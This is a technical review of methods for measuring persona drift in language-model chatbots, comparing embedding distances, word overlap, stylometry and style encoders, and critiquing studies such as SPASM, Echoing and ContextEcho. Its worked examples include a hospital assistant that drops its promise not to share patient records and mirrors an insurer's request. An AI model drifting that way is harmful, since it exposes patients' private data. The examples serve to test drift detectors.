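MMD detects both changes in the table, but this depends on the kernel k. If k is a dot product instead of a Gaussian, MMD² is the squared distance between the two averages, and the lukewarm Ines scores only 0.018. A very large width γ makes the Gaussian kernel behave much like the dot product, while a very small one makes all non-identical answers look equally different. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which uses MMD to detect made-up content in model outputs, sets γ to the 25th percentile of the distances in a separate calibration set.

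To test whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce, a developer can pool the two sets of answers, split the pool at random many times and recompute the MMD for each split. If nearly all the random splits give a smaller MMD, the sets probably differ. Both sets have to contain answers to the same probes in the same proportions, or the test will detect the difference in probes.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies this kind of test to a problem that resembles drift. People trying to copy a commercial model send it many queries that each look innocent, so the detector compares a whole window of queries with normal traffic. Slow persona drift may look similar, with each reply plausible for Ines but the replies as a group too friendly. However, the test can't identify which reply was out of character, and it needs many more answers than one per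 probe.

### SPASM's probes and its echoing clients

Luo and Laban's experiment with SPASM allows a rough check of an embedding distance against human judgement, because they measured the effect of one change in both ways. They relabelled the dialogue history so that each line is marked SELF or PARTNER from the point of view of the model about to speak. The standard transcript has fixed role labels, which may not match that point of view. The dialogue has the same words in the same order in both versions.

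Each conversation in the drift experiment had at most 20 messages. The models ran at temperature 0, which should have made each persona's three conversations very similar to one another, so the 150 conversations probably provide less independent evidence than 150 unrelated conversations would.

The new labels lowered drift on the three probes by the following amounts. The figure in brackets is Cohen's d, the change measured in standard deviations.

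| Model playing both parts | Values | Stress | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.024 (0.30) | 0.042 (0.75) | 0.031 (0.55) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.036 (0.41) | 0.031 (0.27) | 0.006 (0.05) |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.032 (0.38) | 0.032 (0.41) | 0.008 (0.11) |

As a rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A reduction of 0.031 was a medium effect for GPT-4o-mini on motivation but a small one for DeepSeek on stress, because DeepSeek's scores varied about twice as much. DeepSeek's change could easily be due to chance, and Qwen-Plus's change on motivation was hardly larger, yet Luo and Laban report a p-value below 0.001 for Qwen-Plus. With 150 conversations, an effect of 0.11 standard deviations would not normally give such a low p-value unless the test treated every turn as a separate observation or paired the conversations very closely.

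The human check was for echoing, in which one speaker takes over the other's role. In one example, a client sought help because investments and savings confused her. Two messages later she asked the adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" By the end she was telling the adviser, "I'm here for you." Two annotators marked a conversation as echoing if even one message showed a role swap.

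| Model playing both parts | Echoing with standard labels | Echoing with SELF and PARTNER labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 19% | 0% |

The annotators found no echoing with the new labels in any of the nine pairings of the three models. Their figures for the standard labels come from a random sample of 50 conversations per pairing, so the true rate behind the 82 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 90 per cent. With GPT-4o-mini, the new labels eliminated a failure that had affected most conversations, yet the cosine distance fell by at most 0.042. Echoing also fell more than four times as far for GPT-4o-mini as for Qwen-Plus, but the average reduction in distance was only about a third larger (0.032 against 0.024).

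This suggests that the distance is insensitive to a kind of drift that people notice easily, but it doesn't prove it, because the annotators read the conversation while the encoder processed answers to probes that never appeared in it. The confused investor might well have kept describing her own values and worries correctly when probed, much as the models in the ADHD study kept describing their personas after they had stopped acting them out. In that case the small distance would be an accurate measurement of the probe answers. A single slip is also enough to mark a whole conversation as echoing, while a drift score averages over turns. Embedding the client's ordinary messages, or having people rate the probe answers, would show whether the choice of text or the distance was responsible for the mismatch.

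It's also unclear how large 0.042 is. Luo and Laban mention OpenAI's text embeddings only as an example of an encoder for the drift score, and Tacheny's results show that the same distance can mean very different things on different encoders. Luo and Laban also assume that embeddings barely change under paraphrase. If that's wrong, rewording adds some distance under both kinds of label, and a table of differences doesn't show how much.

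The probe about values has a further problem. Luo and Laban intend the questions to be independent of the conversation's topic, but this one asks what guides the client's decisions "in this situation". Before the conversation, the only situation is the one in the persona description. Twenty messages later, the client has discussed it in detail, so a more specific answer would be reasonable even though it lies further from the baseline.

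### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) includes embedding similarity in its Agent Stability Index, an index for groups of AI agents that work together. The index combines twelve measures, including which tools the agents use, how often they agree and how often a person has to step in. Each runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The embedding measure is the cosine similarity between outputs for equivalent inputs at different times, computed with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline.

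Embedding similarity is one of three measures in a group with a weight of 0.30, so it accounts for a tenth of the index. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. If a system started at 0.94, as in one of Rath's control groups, and its embedding similarity fell to zero while nothing else changed, the index would still be at least 0.84, which is too high to signal drift.

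Rath reports that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that drifting systems complete 42 per cent fewer tasks. All these results come from 847 simulated workflows, and the paper describes the effects as projections. They illustrate how the index would behave if agents changed as the simulation assumes, but they are not evidence of how often real agents drift.

The same caution applies to a remark by Rath that would otherwise support the suspicion about SPASM. Rath observes that the group of measures containing the embedding measure declined least, and suggests that embeddings are less sensitive than human judges to subtle changes of meaning. But that group fell by 45 per cent over 500 interactions, compared with 46 per cent for the group that declined fastest. Two of the three measures in the group also don't use embeddings, and because this was a simulation, the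 result depends on how Rath made the agents change.

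## Overlap of words and phrases

One way to measure drift without an encoder is to count the words that two texts share. This takes little computation, and anyone can check the result by hand and see which words produced it. But the method treats different words as wholly unrelated, so "doctor" is as far from "physician" as from "bicycle".

Suppose a hospital assistant's persona includes the promise "I never share patient records without consent". Later in a conversation the model might say "I share patient records without consent", which reverses the promise. Or it might say "Unless the person agrees, their medical file stays private", which keeps the promise in new words.

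### Four measures of one promise

Token Jaccard divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The original promise has seven distinct words and the reversed one has six of them, so J = 6/7, or 0.86. The reworded promise shares no words with the original, so J = 0. Jaccard ignores word order, so "Doctors may not phone patients" and "Patients may not phone doctors" score 1. A difference in length also limits J. If a persona description has 20 distinct words and an answer has 200, J can't exceed 0.1.

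ROUGE-L, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for grading automatic summaries, takes order into account. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that series has L words, the reference has m words and the later answer has n, then

recall = L/m, precision = L/n, F1 = 2L/(m + n)

For the reversed promise, L is 6, so recall is 6/7, precision is 6/6 and F1 is 12/13, or about 0.92. The reworded promise again gets 0. The two sentences about doctors and patients now get 0.6, because only the words "may not phone" appear in the same order in both.

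TF-IDF gives more weight to rare words. Each text becomes a list of numbers, one per word in the vocabulary, and the number for word w is

weight(w) = count of w in the text × log(N / number of texts containing w)

where N is the number of texts in some background collection. The similarity is the cosine between the two lists. Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 answers, "I" appears in 900, "patient" in 500, "never", "records" and "without" in 200 each, "share" in 100 and "consent" in 50. The cosine between the promise and its reversal is then 0.94. With equal weights it would be 0.93, so the weighting makes the reversal look slightly more similar, because the two sentences share "consent" and "share", which are rarer than "never" and so count for more. Some programs also delete very common words, known as stop words, before comparing texts. The English stop-word list in scikit-learn, a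 popular Python library, includes "never", and deleting it makes the two sentences identical.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares word frequencies. If P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of each text made up by word w, and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

It runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for texts with no words in common.

| Measure | Promise without "never" | Reworded promise |
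|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.86 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| TF-IDF cosine | 0.94 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (0 = identical) | 0.08 | 1 |

As with Ines's two answers about her brakes, all four measures place the dangerous sentence much closer to the original.

Jaccard and ROUGE-L work on single answers. TF-IDF can also score one answer, but it needs a larger collection to set the weights, and developers should keep that collection fixed so that the weights don't change during the conversation. Jensen-Shannon divergence needs long samples, because word frequencies in a short text are mostly chance. If the vocabulary has V words and each sample has n, two samples from an unchanged speaker differ on average by about

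(V − 1) / (4n ln 2)

as long as n is much larger than V. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words and samples of 10,000, this noise floor is about 0.036. It falls to 0.0036 with samples of 100,000, which is more than most conversations provide. Counting only a few dozen very common words, as stylometry often does, needs much less text.

### From persona sentences to reference answers

Word overlap was a problem in early research on chatbots with personas. For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write 1,155 short personas and then asked pairs of workers to chat in character. People tend to repeat the profile they have just read, so the software rejected messages that copied it. Other workers reworded each persona. "My father worked for Ford" could become "My dad worked in the car industry", but not "My dad was employed by Ford", which kept too many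 of the same words.

The reworded personas show how much a word-based method depends on shared wording. A simple program tried to pick the real next line of a conversation from 20 candidates using TF-IDF cosine similarity. It was right 21.4 per cent of the time without the persona and 41.0 per cent with the original persona, but only 20.7 per cent with the reworded one. The best trained network in that comparison improved slightly, from 31.8 per cent without the persona to 35.4 per cent with the reworded one.

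Researchers have used word overlap to measure how well a chatbot uses its persona. *Exploiting Persona Information for Diverse Generation of Conversational Responses* (2019) proposed Persona Coverage, which gives rare shared words more weight. Persona-F1, also from 2019, applies the F1 formula to the distinct words in the response and the persona after removing stop words, according to *Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2024). *One Chatbot Per Person* (2021) used both measures to compare new responses with a user's past ones, which is close to a drift score with earlier messages as its reference set.

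When language models began to play well-known characters, researchers started comparing their output with written reference answers. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) collected questions for 100 characters and used ROUGE-L to score models against three sets of answers: plain answers with no character, answers in the character's style, and answers that test knowledge of the character's life. GPT-4 wrote the in-style answers using a prompting method called RoleGPT. When tested, RoleGPT had the highest style score among the English systems, which is unsurprising because it had produced the reference answers.

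Two of the other systems ranked in opposite order on ROUGE-L and in human ratings. The commercial chatbot Character.AI averaged 39.3 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, ahead of the 36.2 of RoleLLaMA-7B, a small model trained on the RoleLLM data. But raters preferred RoleLLaMA-7B to RoleGPT in 52.0 per cent of comparisons, and Character.AI to RoleGPT in only 30.2 per cent. The comparison is rough because there were only three raters and Character.AI answered only 500 of the test questions. *PersonaPKT* (2023) similarly found that word-overlap F1 against reference answers correlated poorly with human ratings in almost all its experiments.

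RoleLLM tests single answers, so it doesn't measure drift, but its pairs of reference answers, one in the character's style and one plain, would suit a drift score. A model that slips out of character should overlap less with the in-style answer and more with the plain one, while a model that only rephrases its answers should overlap less with both.

ROUGE-L is still used in character benchmarks. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) used it to score models trained to play ten roles. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) used it on two of six benchmarks and used judges, multiple-choice accuracy or exact matching on the other four. Newer studies of consistency mostly use other methods. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) scores how well each sentence fits the persona and checks whether repeated answers get similar scores. *PICon* (2026) questions a persona at length,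 repeats some questions, and looks for contradictions and false claims about the world. It also lowers the score for evasive answers, because a model can avoid contradicting itself by saying nothing definite. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* chose a judge model because similarity measures may miss subtle contradictions.

### Copying the persona description

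If the reference is the persona description, a model can get a perfect overlap score by reciting it. For example, a hospital assistant's description might be "I never share patient records without consent." If a visitor asks where to park and the assistant replies with that sentence, the reply has a Jaccard similarity of 1 but doesn't answer the question. Correct directions would probably share no words with the description and therefore score 0.

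Shin, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, measured a milder version of this problem. They gave four models different amounts of persona text and looked at their replies to messages unrelated to the persona. The table gives averages for the Zhang team's dataset. The overuse score rises when a reply includes irrelevant or excessive persona details, so lower is better.

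| Persona text given to the model | Overuse | Persona-F1 | ROUGE-L against a reference reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.598 | 0.052 | 0.097 |
| One irrelevant fact | 0.822 | 0.067 | 0.096 |
| The whole persona | 0.898 | 0.074 | 0.091 |

Persona-F1 rose as the replies got worse, while ROUGE-L barely changed. The overuse score is flawed too, since it was 0.598 even when the models had no persona text to overuse.

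Measures that don't count shared words can have the same fault. In the same test, the score from a classifier that checks whether a reply agrees with the persona rose from 0.112 to 0.919. *PersonaPKT* found that a similar classifier gave high scores to a model that kept repeating "he is a preacher", although human raters tended to ignore the repetition.

Overlap scores can miss copying from the persona when replies are long. On a second dataset with longer personas, Shin and colleagues found that Persona-F1 for replies to relevant messages was 0.115 both with no persona and with the whole persona. They attribute this to replies being longer with the whole persona (134 tokens on average, compared with 110 without a persona), which made the persona's words a smaller share of the text.

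Their alternative score compares the topics of the user's message with those of the reply, using the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The categories are the persona's topics plus one for everything else. The overall score is the harmonic mean of two averages, one over messages that call for the persona and one over messages that don't, so a model can't do well by always or never mentioning its persona. Having so few categories lets the measure handle a single reply, but also makes it coarse. If the message and the reply each have one topic, the score can only be 0 or 1.

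Using in-character answers as the reference avoids much of the problem, because reciting the description would then usually lower the overlap. Overlap with the description is still worth tracking separately, because a rise late in a conversation may mean the model has started to recite its instructions.

### Mirroring the other speaker

Persona drift can also make a model more like the person or model it is talking to. One form is echoing, the role swap seen in Luo and Laban's conversations. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues had already studied it in *Echoing* (2025), using more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents, mostly a customer and a seller negotiating over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. In the sales conversations, the rate of echoing ranged from 5 to 70 per cent depending on the model, and it began on average at turn 7.6.

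Shekkizhar and colleagues detected echoing with a judge model, GPT-4o, which agreed with human reviewers in 91.1 per cent of 150 conversations. They did not try word overlap, but they instructed the judge to look for agents repeating each other's exact language. A developer could count such repetition directly by comparing each message with the other agent's previous one.

For example, an insurer tells the hospital assistant, "We need patient records by Friday to process the claim." The table uses Jaccard similarity to compare three possible replies with the assistant's original promise and with the insurer's message.

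| Assistant's reply | Similarity to its promise | Similarity to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| "I never share patient records without consent" | 1 | 0.13 |
| "Unless the person agrees, their medical file stays private" | 0 | 0.06 |
| "We can send patient records by Friday to process the claim" | 0.13 | 0.75 |

Mirroring lowers overlap with the reference because the partner's words replace the persona's own. Rewording also lowers it, so a low score against the reference can't distinguish the two, but similarity to the insurer can.

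Real conversations are less tidy. *Echoing* prints several exchanges, and counting the distinct words in five customer replies gives the following figures.

| Customer's reply | Echoing? | Jaccard similarity to seller's message | Share of customer's words in seller's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers the seller a car at a lower price | Yes | 0.47 | 63% |
| Confirms the hotel agent's booking | Yes | 0.26 | 32% |
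| Sends the supplier a sales proposal for batteries | Yes | 0.11 | 15% |
| Haggles over a hotel room | No | 0.16 | 23% |
| Accepts a hotel's offer | No | 0.22 | 37% |

The overlap is obvious in the car sale, where the customer repeats the seller's list of features and offers to "include the backup camera for you". The customer who sends the battery proposal has swapped roles completely, but that reply has the lowest overlap of all because the supplier hadn't written a proposal to copy. (The paper abridges this exchange, so its figures are approximate.) The customer who accepts the hotel's offer stays in role, yet 37 per cent of that reply's words come from the seller, compared with 32 per cent in the reply that confirms the booking, because agreeing to a deal involves repeating its terms.

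No threshold would separate the echoing replies from the others in this small set. Comparing the customer's messages with sellers' messages from other conversations might work better. It would reduce the effect of shared prices and room numbers, and might catch sellers' phrases such as "we can meet your requirements" even if this seller never used them.

Echoing fell to 9 per cent when the researchers made agents state their role in a separate field before each message. Overlap scores should exclude that field, because a role label repeated in every turn would make the agent look more consistent than its messages are.

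### Phrases and formats

Overlap is the right measure when the persona requires particular words. RoleLLM counts a character's favourite expressions, such as a pirate's "matey" and "ahoy", as part of its style. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for imitating particular people, includes a user who habitually writes an exclamation like "OMG", so a good imitation should use it too. But another user in the benchmark jokes that a song made their ears pregnant and later that an actor's legs are about to give them a nosebleed. The humour is the same but the words are different, so a search for the first phrase would miss the second joke.

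How often a catchphrase appears matters as well as whether it appears. If a pirate character says "ahoy" in one reply out of five at first and in every reply later, it has become a caricature, but simply searching for the word would not reveal the change. A catchphrase must also be missing from many replies before its absence suggests drift. At a rate of one reply in five, "ahoy" would be missing from ten replies in a row by chance about 11 per cent of the time, and from twenty in a row about 1 per cent of the time.

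Forbidden phrases are easy to search for, but the search has to allow for context. A financial adviser told never to promise "guaranteed returns" can still acceptably say, "Nobody can offer you guaranteed returns." A short function like those of Li and colleagues is enough to check fixed formats, such as a reply that must end with a reference number.

Exact matching is better than a similarity score for checking required wording. If the hospital's lawyers insist on the sentence "I never share patient records without consent", an exact search rejects the version without "never", even though its Jaccard similarity is 0.86. It also correctly rejects the reworded promise.

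## Style features and learned style embeddings

Readers recognise Ines the mechanic by her short sentences, few courtesies and lack of exclamation marks. She has no required phrases that a program could search for. Stylometry measures writing style through countable features, so it can describe hers without an encoder or a judge.

Ines's gruff answer about the brakes has two sentences averaging 5 words, while the polite one that began "Great question!" has two averaging 11. The polite answer also has a comma and an exclamation mark, which the gruff one lacks. The dangerous answer ("Ride it till I've changed them") averages 4.5 words per sentence, so by these counts it is typical of her.

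### Features that a program can count

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Function words | Share of words that are "the", "of", "you" or "not" |
| Punctuation | Commas, dashes or exclamation marks per 100 words |
| Sentence length | Average number of words per sentence |
| Character sequences | Frequency of short strings such as "n't" or "ing" |
| Grammatical categories | Share of nouns, past-tense verbs or subordinate clauses |

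Function words serve a grammatical purpose and reveal little about a text's subject. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used them in 1963 to study who wrote the disputed Federalist Papers. Function words remain popular style features because writers need them on every subject and rarely choose them deliberately. Counting character sequences captures contractions, word endings and punctuation together, but it also captures pieces of topic words, such as the "rak" in "brake".

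Researchers don't agree on a best set of features. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for measures of style, tested several. One set consisted of 390 function words and 69 phrases such as "instead of". Another consisted of 96 grammatical and word-choice features in the tradition of the linguist Douglas Biber, who published a list of 67 in 1988. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), a study of authorship, used Biber's 67 features and 29 later additions.

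### Burrows's Delta

The raw counts differ greatly in size. "The" might make up 5 per cent of a text and "whom" 0.01 per cent, so the common words would dominate a plain sum of differences. Stylometry therefore standardises each feature with a z-score, as researchers sometimes do with distances:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the feature's value in one text, and μ and σ are its average and standard deviation in a collection of texts.

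In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a distance that averages the absolute differences between z-scores. For texts A and B and n words,

Delta(A, B) = (1/n) × [ |z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)| ]

Suppose a developer pools many of Ines's early replies and many of her late ones, then counts three function words in each pool. The rates below are per 100 words.

| Word | Collection average | Standard deviation | Early Ines | Late Ines | z early | z late | Difference |
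|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| you | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| I | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Delta is (1.5 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 1.5, so the rates of these words changed by 1.5 standard deviations on average. The change in "I" was a third as large as the change in "the" in raw counts, but two thirds as large after standardising, because the rate of "I" varies less in the collection than the rate of "the". In practice, Delta usually compares the rates of a hundred or more words.

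The choice of collection affects Delta only through the standard deviations. The averages cancel out, since z(A) − z(B) is the difference between the two rates divided by σ. If the collection contains many different personas, σ is large and Delta is small. If it contains only Ines's in-character replies, Delta measures how unusual the change is for her. But Ines never uses exclamation marks, so their σ in that collection is zero, and the formula divides by zero for the feature that would reveal the polite Ines. Adding some replies from other personas solves this.

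### Pooling short replies

Function words are common, but a chat reply contains only a few of them. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of a speaker's words, a 100-word reply will contain five on average, and anything from three to seven would be normal. For a word with rate p, the average absolute difference between two samples of n words from an unchanged speaker is about

√( 4p(1 − p) / (πn) )

if each word is an independent draw. Dividing by σ and averaging over the three words in the table gives Delta's noise floor. At the collection's average rates, it is about 2.4 for samples of 100 words, 0.76 for 1,000 and 0.24 for 10,000. Comparing two 100-word replies would thus give a larger Delta by chance than Ines's real change of 1.5. Actual noise is often higher, because words cluster. A reply with instructions, for example, may say "you" in every sentence.

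Studies of literature point to similar amounts of text. Maciej Eder found in 2015 that reliably identifying who wrote a modern novel took a sample of about 5,000 words. Ines would need to give 500 ten-word replies to produce that much text.

Developers can pool replies in several ways. Joining consecutive replies from one conversation is simple, but it makes it harder to tell when the persona changed. Joining replies from the same turn of many conversations preserves the timing and shows how the persona changes on average, but not which conversations drifted. A developer can also generate dozens of answers from the same point in a conversation, as long as the temperature is above zero. But answers to the same probe will repeat many of the same words, so fifty of them contain less information than fifty answers to different probes.

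### ContextEcho's six features

A single reply can be enough to measure drift if the developer knows what kind of change to expect. In *ContextEcho*, the benchmark for long coding sessions, the expected change is that the model stops disclaiming preferences and starts expressing them. A program computes six numbers to describe each probe answer, without using a judge.

| Feature | How the program computes it |
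|---|---|
| Hedging | Matches per 100 characters with phrases such as "I don't have" and "as an AI" |
| Expressive phrases | Matches per 100 characters with phrases such as "I love" and "my favorite" |
| Explicit commitment | 1 if the answer names something on a fixed list (Python, Beethoven, chess and so on) and has an expressive phrase but no hedge, otherwise 0 |
| Em dashes | Number in the answer |
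| Paragraph breaks | Number of blank lines between paragraphs |
| Length | Base-10 logarithm of the number of characters |

The logarithm makes a change from 100 to 200 characters count as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000.

The researchers applied principal component analysis to 600 responses, some given after a real coding session and some after filler. This method finds the weighted sum of the features that varies most across responses, called the first component, then the next most variable sum uncorrelated with it, and so on. The first component accounted for 35 per cent of the variance. If the six standardised features were uncorrelated, each component would account for about 17 per cent, so some of the features vary together. The other components still account for 65 per cent of the variance.

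The analysis did not use the judge's ratings, which the researchers added afterwards as colours on a plot. The judge had more often rated responses as drifted when they scored high on the first component. *ContextEcho* treats this as independent evidence that the drift is real and not an artefact of the judge.

The two measures are less independent than that suggests. The judge's rubric gives 0 to a committed first-person claim with no hedge and 3 to a fully hedged answer. The hedging feature counts hedging phrases, and the commitment feature nearly restates the rule for a 0, so the choice of features made some agreement likely. Repeating the analysis with only em dashes, paragraph breaks and length, which aren't in the rubric, would be a better check. Even then, longer answers tend to have more dashes and paragraphs, so the first component might mostly measure length.

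The word lists also misclassify some answers. One answer that the judge rated 0 begins "Python — for the same reason it dominates ML research". This is plainly a commitment, but the commitment feature is 0 for the portion that *ContextEcho* prints, because it contains no phrase from the expressive list. Another answer contains "I'd say Python" and gets a 1, although the judge considered it only partly drifted. "I can't recommend Rust enough" would count as hedging, because "I can't" is on the list of hedges.

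These errors are at least easy to find, since anyone can read the lists. But the lists only suit this persona. Ines is supposed to have opinions about brake pads, so for her, more hedging would be the sign of drift.

### A chatbot that adapts to its user

Some chatbots are meant to change their style. People in conversation tend to pick up each other's way of speaking, and a companion chatbot that does the same may seem warmer. Brandt (2025), in *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, studied how much a chatbot can adapt before its persona seems unstable.

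Brandt recruited 162 people to chat for ten minutes with a companion called Kagami. Some got a version that kept its own style, and others got one instructed to copy the user's style. A program described each message with eight numbers: informality, sentiment, average sentence length, ease of reading, and the shares of function words, social words, emotional words and thinking-related words. Brandt standardised these numbers using 1,221 replies from the version that didn't adapt, then averaged the standardised scores for those replies to get a profile of Kagami's normal style.

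Synchrony is the cosine similarity between the chatbot's style and the user's, and stability is the cosine similarity between the chatbot's styles in consecutive turns. Brandt replayed the users' messages under several policies, including one that moves the chatbot's style towards the user's but limits the size of each step.

| Policy | Synchrony | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the user fully | 1.000 | 0.542 |
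| Copy the user in limited steps | 0.829 | 0.878 |
| Don't adapt | 0.079 | 1.000 |

The trade-off looks favourable in this simulation, where limited copying raised stability by 62 per cent and lowered synchrony by 17 per cent. But the simulation only manipulates lists of numbers and assumes that the chatbot achieves each target style exactly. When Brandt had real models write the replies in 25 of the conversations, limited copying raised stability by 0.131 with GPT-4.1 nano and by 0.163 with Claude Sonnet 4, and lowered synchrony by 0.083 with both. These gains in stability were less than half as large as in the simulation. In simulations on three public collections of dialogue, limited copying also raised stability and lowered synchrony, but the loss of synchrony was often much larger.

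Brandt's stability measure compares each reply with the previous turn, so a chatbot that slid slowly into the user's style would score well. The measure also ignores how far replies depart from Kagami's normal style, because standardising puts that style at zero and cosine similarity compares only the directions of departure. For example, two replies with z-scores of (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) on two features are both almost exactly in character, yet their cosine similarity is −1. Two replies at (3, 3) and (4, 4) are far out of character but have a cosine similarity of 1. Burrows's Delta would give 0.2 for the first pair and 1 for the second. When z-scores are centred on the persona, a distance that accounts for the size of departures is safer.

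The same centring undermines the profile, because replies standardised with their own averages always average to zero, and cosine similarity with a zero vector is undefined. Brandt still reports similarities to the profile of 0.079 for full copying and 0.106 for limited copying, which may come from rounding error. The synchrony of 0.079 for the non-adapting policy uses the same vector. In the three public collections the profile isn't zero, because Brandt standardised it with each collection's own averages.

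Brandt also compared the eight-feature synchrony score with a traditional score for matching function words and found a rank correlation of 0.062 across 2,470 turns. Brandt concludes that the eight features capture a good deal that function words miss. The low correlation also means that two reasonable measures of whether a chatbot is copying its user can produce nearly unrelated rankings of the same turns.

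### Embeddings trained on authorship

A style embedding replaces the list of features with an encoder that learns which features matter. Labelling style by hand is slow, so developers use authorship as a substitute. They assume that texts by the same person have a similar style, and train the encoder to place those texts close together and texts by different people further apart. Rivera Soto and others released an influential early example, LUAR, in 2021, and trained it on text from about a million Reddit users.

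People often write about the same things repeatedly, so an encoder can identify authors by their subjects instead of their style. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to discourage this. For each of 210,000 Reddit comments, they chose another comment by the same author and a comment by someone else from the same conversation. With cosine distance d, one version of their training minimises

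loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.5)

where a is the original comment, p is the one by the same author and n is the one by someone else. The loss reaches zero once n is at least 0.5 further from a than p is. Because a and n come from one conversation, their shared subject gives the encoder no help in telling the authors apart.

The resulting encoder was sensitive to punctuation and even to whether a writer typed straight or curly apostrophes. This is a drawback for measuring persona drift, because a software update that changed the apostrophes in a chatbot's output could raise the drift score even though the persona hadn't changed.

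Learned embeddings also need pooling, though much less than function words do. When Wegmann and colleagues tested this encoder on single comments from the same conversation, it distinguished same-author pairs from different-author pairs with an AUROC of 0.69. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports an AUROC for LUAR on blogs of 0.76 with one post and 0.96 with five. Persona drift within a conversation may be harder to detect than a switch from one blogger to another.

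Newer encoders mostly change the training pairs. StyleDistance was trained on artificial texts designed to separate style from subject, and mStyleDistance extends this to several languages. MSR, another multilingual encoder, was trained on text from 4.5 million authors with some of the content words hidden. Multi-LUAR, from *Layered Insights*, instead uses all of the encoder's layers. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) trains an encoder called LUSR without authorship information, using the task of recovering a text from its paraphrase.

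Rivera Soto and colleagues compared 40 models and sets of features on 96 datasets, and none was best at everything. The table gives some of their English results, for which the maximum score is 100.

| Method | Overall | Finding texts by the same author |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR (Reddit version) | 50.8 | 77.6 |
| STAR, trained on several social media sites | 50.8 | 67.0 |
| StyleDistance | 49.3 | 49.6 |
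| Weighted short sequences | 41.5 | 51.0 |
| Hand-counted surface and grammatical features | 41.0 | 39.5 |
| all-mpnet, a general sentence encoder | 40.3 | 49.0 |
| Function words | 36.5 | 43.1 |

StyleDistance came first when the team reweighted the results to fit a definition of style that doesn't depend on authorship. That weighting arguably suits a drift score better, because the same model writes all of Ines's lines. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared six encoders and used a version of LUAR, because its task was to tell individual people apart.

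A style encoder's accuracy also depends on the texts it was trained on. In *Layered Insights* (2025), LUAR placed the right author among its top eight candidates 70 per cent of the time when trained and tested on Reddit, but only 15 per cent when trained on fan fiction and tested on Reddit. Multi-LUAR did better than LUAR in all six tests on unfamiliar kinds of text, but its score in the fan fiction to Reddit test was still only 21 per cent. Replies from a chatbot playing a mechanic are unlike most of the text these encoders were trained on, so the encoders' published accuracy may not carry over.

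### One model in several personas

Training on authorship makes an encoder less sensitive to some changes in tone. A person may be brusque with colleagues and polite to customers, but training moves the embeddings of both kinds of message closer together because they have the same author. Similarly, the same model produces Ines's messages before and after she turns polite, so an encoder that identified that model perfectly in all its roles would give her a drift score of zero.

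A result in *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) suggests that hand-counted style features can barely change even when a persona changes the content. Saeed and Razniewski had models write encyclopedia articles in three personas: scientific and neutral, left-leaning, and conservative. For each model and topic, they took 30 subjects that all three personas had covered and compared the articles in pairs. The content clearly differed. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles averaged 3.5 words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" per 1,000, compared with 2.1 in the conservative ones. But the cosine similarity between the articles' counts of 100 function words stayed in the range 0.96 to 0.98, which Saeed and Razniewski interpret as a sign of the model's stable identity.

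High similarities are normal for this measure, however, because a few very common words dominate the counts in almost any English text. In the earlier example, Ines's rates for "the", "you" and "I" changed from (3.0, 1.2, 2.0) to (4.5, 2.8, 2.5). Delta was 1.5, a substantial change, but the cosine similarity of the unstandardised rates is 0.98. A range of 0.96 to 0.98 could therefore hide real differences in style between the personas. We could conclude that the measure identifies the model only if the similarity between different models writing about the same subject were clearly lower.

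The articles' section headings gave very different results. With GPT-5-mini, the headings that two personas chose for the same subject had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.02 to 0.06. With Llama-3.3-70B, the similarity was 0.77 to 0.98, so the model used nearly the same outline whatever its persona. A drift score based on outlines would therefore change greatly when GPT-5-mini switched persona and hardly at all when Llama-3.3-70B did. These personas are editorial viewpoints within a formal genre, and a change from gruff mechanic to polite assistant would probably affect function words more. Still, the fact that a measure can identify authors or models is not evidence that it can detect a change of persona.

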